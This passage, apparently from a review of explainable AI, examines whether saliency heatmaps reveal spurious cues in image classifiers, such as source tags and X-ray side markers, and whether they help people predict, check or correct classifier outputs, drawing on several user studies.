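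The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but didn't prove it. The method might have exaggerated the relevance of a patch of high-contrast text, or the tag might have added only a little to a decision based mostly on the horse. The researchers used the heatmap to choose where to edit the images, and the edits established the tag's effect. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse", while the deep network's decision hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

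The classifier that failed was not a deep network, so the example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that heatmaps can expose the cues deep networks use. Finding the failure also depended on looking at the right images, since four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

### Clustering heatmaps

Few people will look through thousands of heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore propose spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them first:

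1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group them by similarity, using a standard technique called spectral clustering.
4. Look for a large jump in the list of eigenvalues that the clustering produces, which indicates how many clearly separate groups there are.
5. Have a person inspect the groups and judge whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the class.

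For example, step 4 might receive four heatmaps, two bright on the horse and two bright in a corner, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. One common version of the technique builds a matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to the others (1.2) on the diagonal and the negated similarities elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

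SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images: those centred on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other surroundings, on the tag in upright photographs, and on the tag in wide photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking upright and wide photographs to one format leaves it in different places. If so, SpRAy would be less able to find a cue whose position varies between images.

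SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the borders of non-square ones, and in aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps was bright on this padding, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had not noticed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

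### Chest X-rays from two sources

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what the networks would learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, preprint 2020, journal publication 2021).

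Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. In the second, both kinds came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The same gap appeared with simpler networks, and also when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

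To find out why, the researchers used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines (here, negative training images). Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows, or the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as it should, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

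They then tested these suspected cues by editing the X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image. It raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Because pasting anything into an X-ray can change a network's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's log odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

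This control makes the result more convincing than the heatmaps alone would. The heatmap method's axioms guarantee less than DeGrave and colleagues claim. Their paper says the method provably marks important pixels and no unimportant ones, but the earlier example shows that it can miss a dark pixel when the baseline is black.

Testing on X-rays from a second hospital would not have exposed every cue. Some differences in patient positioning appeared in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either. A classifier that relies on such features may keep its accuracy in a new hospital without detecting the disease. Heatmaps can help reveal this reliance even when accuracy doesn't drop. However, the researchers already had good reason to suspect the side markers, since an earlier study had found that a pneumonia classifier could exploit text on X-rays.

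*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names such cues as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic. It recommends checking the data before training a model.

### Faults inherited from a pretrained network

Many classifiers are now small additions to a large pretrained network. This network has learned without labels for the task, and it turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. If the representation emphasises the wrong feature, every classifier built on it may inherit the fault. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint of a 2025 journal paper, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in several pretrained networks.

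One was PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate. But it wrongly labelled as positive 40% of the negative X-rays that came from the same source as the positive ones (10 of only 25 images).

A representation has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why the network represents two images as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying matching numbers in the two representations and adding the products. Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to divide each number among the parts of its image and then multiplies the shares. Suppose one number is 3 for the first X-ray, with 2 from a text label and 1 from the lungs. The matching number for the second X-ray is 2, all from a text label. The product is 6, of which BiLRP assigns 4 to the pair of labels and 2 to the first X-ray's lungs paired with the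 second X-ray's label. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text that appeared in both images.

The general-purpose network CLIP showed a similar weakness. BiLRP results suggested that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. The researchers confirmed this by adding the logo to every image in a truck classification task, which lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy returned to 85.0% with the logo and was 85.2% without it. A comparable network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points when the logo was added.

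In pictures of fish, two other pretrained networks responded to the people holding the fish. When the test included only pictures with people, one network's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and the other's from 83.1% to 75.6%. The network trained with labels also lost 2 percentage points, so part of the drop may be because these pictures are harder to classify.

### Planted cues

These successes involved visible cues, and someone had to recognise them as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised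 dog breeds.

To check that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For clean networks, this share had to stay below 10% for every cue. They then computed heatmaps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests (1 means identical). The table gives the range over the four methods for the hand X-rays.

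| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the cue, cue-reliant network: actual heatmap and one that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Image without the cue: cue-reliant network and clean network | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Image with the cue: cue-reliant network and clean network | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row covers a user who knows the cue and picks an image that contains it. The heatmaps then mark the tag fairly well, but not the blur. (The exact figures for blur need some caution, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.)

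The second row covers a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the cue to this user. The heatmaps of the two networks did differ: for three of the four methods, their similarity was below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues call weak. But an auditor usually has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with. Noise also lowers the similarity index, so the heatmaps may differ for reasons other than the cue.

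The third row shows false alarms. On tagged images, even the clean network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a heatmap that marks only the tag, so a user could wrongly conclude that a network relies on a tag it ignores. Guided backpropagation had both the best detection score for the tag and the worst false-alarm score. Zheng and colleagues argue that its heatmaps are filtered copies of the image, which would explain both scores, because a crisp tag would then show up whether or not the network uses it. They also count the detection of spurious cues among the successes of LRP and related methods. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, so their figures don't show how often LRP raises false alarms.

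### Users who knew and users who didn't

The same paper describes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue:

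| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It was the only method that led participants to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they had been warned. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone has thought of that cue and collected examples of it.

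Heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt rather than rejection. Clean classifiers shown with heatmaps received a 4, so the heatmaps may have had some value as a warning, though much less than the horse example might suggest. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that puts all types of explanation on one scale, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that some types may be able to detect unknown cues. The study with 200 participants more directly addresses the separate question of whether a person would notice the cue.

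### Cues without a place

A heatmap shows where a cue is, so it reveals a tag better than a blur, a tint or an overall texture, which are spread across the image. Suppose a cue adds 5 to the class score. Each pixel gets 0.01 if the cue is a 500-pixel tag, but only about 0.0001 if it is a faint tint across a 224 × 224 image. Software usually scales the colours to the strongest pixel, so the tint would be invisible next to almost any local feature, even though it adds as much to the score as the tag.

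A heatmap that marks the background doesn't show which property of the background matters. A user might conclude that the classifier relies on the scenery when it actually relies on the blur. Heatmaps can also miss blur altogether, because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels and heatmaps score pixels one at a time. Suppose a classifier's output is 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which is highest when two neighbouring pixels are equal. The output is 1 both for two mid-grey pixels and for a black baseline. Integrated gradients divides the difference between these outputs among the pixels, so both pixels get zero.

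Kauffmann and colleagues found this problem in a program that looks for manufacturing defects by measuring how far a new image is from images of defect-free products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, but also showed some unexplained relevance in the background. To find the source of this background relevance, the researchers divided the score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. Spatial frequencies range from low, which describe broad changes in brightness across the image, to high, which describe fine detail.

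For example, if two pixels differ from a sound product by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10, and the pixels contribute 9 and 1. The same 10 also splits into a low-frequency part, (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and a high-frequency part, (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. The program's output is unchanged, but the second split shows how much of it comes from fine detail.

In the real program, most of the unexplained relevance came from high frequencies. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore tested it on images shrunk with a better algorithm, which smooths away fine detail. The program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the images had improved. Blurring the program's input largely solved the problem. They present their findings as the first of this kind for unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it examined relied on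 wrong cues in at least some cases.

Another approach is to search the dataset for cues that aren't confined to one part of an image, such as sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses models that each detect one type of cue. If such a model can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that cue. The study found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method shows which cues a classifier could exploit, but not whether a particular classifier uses them.

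Newer methods go beyond a single heatmap by also assigning relevance to individual neurons and the concepts they respond to, according to *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains* from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of LRP's developers work. These methods could help identify what in the background matters, if someone can tell what the neurons stand for.

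### What a clean heatmap is worth

Users are most likely to spot a wrong cue when it is small, visible and in roughly the same place in each image. They also have to generate the heatmap for the class that the cue supports, since a heatmap for "car" need not show what would count towards "horse". Finally, they need to know enough about the subject to see that the marked area is irrelevant. Most people can dismiss a watermark, but a radiologist is needed to recognise that the diaphragm is not where one usually looks for COVID-19.

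The inspected images must also contain the cue. If a fifth of the images in a class have a tag, ten randomly chosen ones have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If only 1% have it, the chance is 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 images. Clustering helps because it covers the whole collection, but a very rare cue may not form its own group.

When a heatmap marks a suspicious area, editing that area shows whether the classifier's output depends on it. This doesn't prove that the dependence is a fault, because the marked feature may be a suppressor like the wall pixel. A more informative test is to measure accuracy on images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the class, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo.

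A clean heatmap is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because it may look the same whether or not the classifier uses a hidden cue. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier relies on blur, and that heatmaps look clean in 90% of the cases where it does and in all cases where it doesn't. After seeing clean heatmaps, the auditor should lower the estimate only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. The auditor would learn far more by blurring some test images and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

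## Do heatmaps help people predict, check or correct a classifier?

Tests that alter images or retrain networks measure how a heatmap relates to a classifier, but not whether it helps the person looking at it. To measure that, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of these, 47 compared using heatmaps with having no explanation. Among those 47, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. These add up to more than 47 because one study can report a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts also don't reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

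Heatmaps helped people more often with questions about the classifier, such as what it would output, than with questions about the image, such as which species of bird it shows. The evidence is most consistent for finding faults, such as reliance on the source tag in the horse photographs, although participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues tended to doubt a faulty classifier rather than reject it.

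### Predicting the output for a new image

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this online with 64 people who had a technical background. The classifier was a VGG-16 network adapted to the PASCAL VOC photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a particular object, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half.

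As an aid, participants saw 12 similar training images for each photograph, together with the network's answers. Six were correct detections, three were animals the network had missed, and three were false detections. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph itself, since it might have revealed the answer. Independently of the heatmaps, half saw the network's scores for the examples.

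Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). This gain amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs. Accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 0 to 11 points. Showing the scores made no significant difference.

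Both groups also did worse than they would have by always answering "yes". The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so that strategy would have been right 71% of the time. Participants didn't know these proportions, but the comparison shows how little they could predict from the examples, with or without heatmaps.

Participants' mistakes came mostly from overestimating the network. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures for the errors, 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses. These figures fit the overall results if they cover only participants who saw heatmaps. In that case, nearly all of the benefit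 came from photographs that the network got wrong. But Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of outcome.

The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features that the network seemed sensitive to, and in the heatmap groups, 83.9% of these were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned general properties such as colour or background. Heatmaps could therefore be a disadvantage if the network depends on contrast or lighting.

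This experiment bears most directly on deep Taylor decomposition of those described here, but it used LRP with α = 2 and β = 1. Its heatmaps show evidence against the class in blue, and the z⁺ rule leaves that evidence out, so the small benefit may not apply to deep Taylor heatmaps.

### Knowing where without knowing what

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment of the same kind with 1,150 online participants, 723 of whom passed the checks for the three main tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations. Groups of about 30 people saw one of six types of heatmap (plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion) or no heatmap. Another group saw a decoy that marks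 eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. The decoy tests whether any added picture would help simply by making people pay more attention.

The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No heatmap | Decoy | Highest with a heatmap | Significantly better than no heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a classifier that relies on the background | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
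| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox, half of them misclassified | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (gradient) | none |

Heatmaps greatly helped people see that the classifier was using snow or grass to tell wolves from huskies. They also helped non-botanists learn which details of a leaf the classifier used. They did not help people understand why it confused two species of fox.

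Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. In the husky task, the location is enough, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can work out that snow matters. But when a fox's ear is highlighted, people can't tell whether the classifier responds to its shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. The correlation was strong, but there were only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, such as the classifier used and how often it was wrong.

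No method was best in every case. The plain gradient gave no significant benefit for huskies and wolves but was among the best for leaves. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that helped people with one classifier will help with another.

Müller proposes a similar explanation for the literature as a whole, that heatmaps help when a task requires people to know where something is. In one study, one type of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose moves, while two other types made them play worse. In other studies, people learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test when heatmaps were used as feedback during training. The explanation is plausible, but Müller had to infer what each task demanded from its description after seeing the results, and she acknowledges that such judgements are prone to error. An experiment that varied only whether location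 was enough to solve the task would be stronger evidence.

### Judging whether an output is right

People who use a classifier often only need to know whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw an image and the label a ResNet-34 network had given it, and decided whether the label was correct. About half judged images of everyday objects and other ImageNet classes, and the rest judged images of dog breeds. Everyone also saw the network's confidence score (the probability it gave to the label), a short definition of the class and three typical images of it.

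Some groups saw nothing more. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the class score. Another group saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made without this classifier. A final group saw the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented as most similar to the image.

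| Shown in addition to the label and confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Each group had at least 30 people, and the standard deviation of individual accuracy was 6 to 8 points on ImageNet and 9 to 11 on dog breeds. The difference of 0.1 points between Grad-CAM and no heatmap therefore has a margin of error of about 4 points. On ImageNet, people shown similar training images were significantly more accurate than those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. On dog breeds, people shown either extremal perturbation heatmaps or similar training images were significantly less accurate than those shown only the confidence score.

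These percentages don't represent everyday use. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, which had been altered slightly to make the network fail. Rejecting every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, which is better than any group did on the dog images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for the original ImageNet photographs, most of which are labeled correctly. Automatically accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would give the right decision in 80.8% of cases. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also had a heatmap reached up to 88.8%.

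The heatmap made without the classifier also beat the automatic rule, by about 6 to 8 points. It contains no information about why the classifier chose the label, so at least part of the benefit of heatmaps must have another source. Drawing attention to the main object may be enough to help people recognise it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people with this heatmap rejected more labels, which helps whenever the classifier is wrong.

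Unlike heatmaps, similar training images give people something to compare. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a "lorikeet". The three lorikeets retrieved from the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. A heatmap would mark the bird whatever its species. For dogs, the comparison often failed because the retrieved images showed a nearly identical breed. With ordinary dog photographs, however, people shown similar images made the correct decision 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than the automatic rule (81.1%). Groups with heatmaps or scores alone did worse than the rule.

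### Believing wrong outputs

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw an image with one explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

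Such a small difference makes this kind of checking nearly useless. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a user accepts its outputs at the rates found for birds. The user would decide correctly in only 68% of cases, compared with 90% if they accepted every output.

Kim and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction. Their study had no group without explanations, because people with neither class names nor heatmaps would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show that the heatmaps caused this belief, and a general inclination to say "correct" could produce similar numbers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects to the design because people use fine-grained rating scales in very different ways when the concept is vague. That paper is mainly about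 explanations that compare parts of an image with learned examples, but the objection also applies to ratings of heatmaps.

In their main task, Kim and colleagues avoided ratings by showing participants heatmaps for four possible classes and asking which class was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird images, participants chose the right class 71.2% of the time when the classifier's own prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for random guessing. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the class the classifier favoured, but didn't help them find the right class when the classifier was wrong.

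Across studies, Müller found that heatmaps helped with tasks about the image only when the classifier was right, but usually helped more with tasks about the classifier when it was wrong. This may be because a heatmap of a correct output directs people to useful evidence in the image. A heatmap of a wrong output can show that the classifier relied on the background, but it may also direct someone making a diagnosis to the wrong part of the image.

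### Diagnosis with a biased model

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the images. Clinicians might do better, because they can recognise when a heatmap marks something irrelevant to a disease. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but that nobody had established whether they do.

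Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 226 clinicians received a model's predictions with explanations and 231 received them without. The clinicians assessed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw nine cases, including two without model output as a baseline.

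*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Because the baseline was clinicians working without help, this gain doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The paper also reports that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

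The failure with the biased model occurred even though the explanations showed signs of the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, people with the right kind of heatmap did discover that the classifier used the background, but they only had to predict the classifier's output and had 15 examples to learn from. A clinician has to diagnose the patient, notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and then disregard a prediction that otherwise looks plausible. The clinician study used written cases in a survey, so it doesn't show how often such errors would occur on a ward.

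A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that separates the effect of heatmaps from that of predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both. The 0.8-point increase after heatmaps were added was not statistically significant, and practice with the task could account for some of it because the heatmaps always came last.

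Most of these studies used heatmaps from convolutional networks. Müller lists ResNet, VGG and Inception as the most common types. The neurosurgeon result fits the earlier findings, and there is no obvious reason why using a vision transformer would change them. Even a perfectly faithful transformer heatmap would mark only a location in the image, which is of little help when two dog breeds differ in the shape of their ears.

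Models that combine images with language can add an explanation in words, which might tell users what the model found in the region a heatmap highlights. A test of this would need to separate the effect of the model's advice from that of its explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* has a suitable design for text. It randomly assigned 101 physicians to receive no advice, a model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. But it compares only text formats, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap adds anything.

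### Automatic scores and human benefit

Developers often choose an attribution method by its score in an automatic test, which costs less than an experiment with people. Three of the user studies checked whether these scores predict how much a heatmap helps users, and none found that they did.

Colin and colleagues scored heatmaps with a deletion test, which works much like region perturbation. Heatmaps that scored higher were no more helpful, and may even have been slightly less so. Nguyen and colleagues instead measured how well each heatmap agreed with a box that people had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between this agreement and correct decisions was at most 0.22, so agreement accounts for at most about 5% of the variation. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlation was close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation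 between a heatmap's location and participants' confidence in the prediction.

The deletion test can still be a good measure of faithfulness. But as Colin and colleagues point out, a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful and useless to almost everyone. An explanation is useful only if a person can understand it and needs the information it contains, and a deletion test measures neither.

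Müller also found that the quality of heatmaps had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. For example, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. They already knew where the face was, and the hard part was judging age from wrinkles. But bad heatmaps can do harm when a task depends on location. In a simulated quality inspection that Müller cites, people were less accurate with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

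### Liking an explanation

Heatmaps often look more successful in surveys than in experiments. The medical imaging review includes a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and ease of understanding, but the survey can't show whether Grad-CAM would improve their diagnoses. In another study from the review, 118 participants saw LRP heatmaps, LIME explanations, or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to get a different output. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and high ratings don't prove that people make better decisions.

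In *HIVE*, participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Yet many of the same explanations had hardly helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants' average rating of their own understanding of the method fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

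The opposite can happen too. In the experiment with cats and horses, heatmaps slightly improved people's forecasts but did not make them more confident.

Greater trust is useful only if people trust correct outputs more than incorrect ones. Müller describes several studies in which heatmaps increased agreement with the classifier without making people more accurate. In one, heatmaps led people to agree more often when the classifier's confidence was low and less often when it was high. In another, clear and well-placed heatmaps made people more likely to agree with the classifier whether or not it was right. Heatmaps also led medical experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients. The smoother heatmaps that Samek and Müller suggest for ordinary users could therefore also make people more likely to accept errors.

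### Would trained developers do better?

A common objection is that these experiments test the wrong people for too short a time. Participants in *HIVE* spent about seven minutes on a Grad-CAM study, and those in Colin and colleagues' study spent five to eight minutes. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only about 6% used AI experts. Developers may work with one classifier for months, know its training data, and compare hundreds of heatmaps.

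Interviews support the reply to some extent. In two publications that Müller reviews, professional developers said heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model used. They also used heatmaps to spot unreasonable attention and to work out why a model failed on new data. In a realistic fault-finding exercise, experts relied on heatmaps more than less experienced participants did. Heatmaps also helped laypeople with such questions about the classifier, so it would be surprising if they had no value for developers.

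In the same research, even some experienced developers stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few heatmaps. They then couldn't tell whether it affected the whole dataset, and it wasn't always clear how to fix it. Working with heatmaps also took considerable effort. Such interviews can't show how many faults the same people would have found without heatmaps, because they record only what developers believe helped them.

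Expertise helped even less with judging individual outputs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM decided correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for laypeople with the same heatmaps. The six who saw similar training images reached 76.7%. The differences are uncertain with so few people, but nothing suggests that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes it much more useful for this task. Experts in the type of image being classified didn't usually benefit either. In one example from Müller's review, experts classified sonar images of mines no better with heatmaps.

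There is less evidence on whether heatmaps help people repair a classifier. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which participants looked at explanations of a text classifier and removed words that seemed unlikely to help on new data. After several rounds, the classifier became more accurate on such data. But no group did the same task without explanations, so the improvement might have come from people's general knowledge of which words made sense. Image classifiers are harder to repair this way because "snow" is not a separate input that a person can remove.

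Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last several days or weeks and cover many classes. Such a study could test the claim about developers by giving two groups the same classifiers with planted faults. Both groups could edit images and inspect errors, but only one would have heatmaps. Researchers could then compare how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised, and whether its repairs improved accuracy on images without the spurious cues.

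## Is an explanation of a single result enough to understand a classifier?

Heatmaps gave people only modest help in many of the experiments. Better methods or more practice might improve on that. But a heatmap, however faithful, may also lack something that a person needs in order to understand a classifier. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. To understand a decision is to be able to say how it would have differed if the case had been different, and on what grounds the classifier made it.
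2. A heatmap gives places in one image and a weight for each place.
3. Places and weights in one image don't settle how the decision would differ in other cases, or what its grounds were.
4. So a heatmap does not give understanding of the decision, and still less of the classifier, which decides about many images.

### Two classifiers and a red ball

A constructed case can test whether places and weights leave the grounds open. Take images of 3 × 3 pixels, in which every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. At this size a ball is a plus sign, with five bright pixels and four black corners. Two classifiers label an image "toy" if its score is at least 3:

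colour score = sum of the red values of all nine pixels

shape score = max(0, brightness of the five ball pixels − brightness of the four corners)

A pixel's brightness is the sum of its three values. In the red ball, each of the five ball pixels has a red value of 1, and every other value is 0.

| Image | Colour score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 5 | 5 |
| Green ball | 0 | 5 |
| Red square | 9 | 1 |

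Both classifiers classify the red ball as a toy, and their heatmaps for it are identical, with 1 on each ball pixel and 0 on each corner. Gradient × input, occlusion with black and the z⁺ rule all produce this heatmap, and so do integrated gradients and Shapley values with a black baseline. Showing the three colour channels separately wouldn't distinguish the classifiers, because both have attributions of 1 for red and 0 for green and blue.

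The heatmaps are also faithful, since blackening any set of the marked pixels lowers each score by exactly the sum of those pixels' attributions, so the method isn't at fault. But the two classifiers disagree about a green ball and a red square, and the heatmap doesn't show which classifier produced the result.

In Rudin's 2019 example, the classifier stays the same and the class being explained changes, yet one photograph's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are very similar. A method that responds more strongly to the class might make those heatmaps differ, but it wouldn't help with the ball example, where one heatmap fits two different reasons for the same decision.

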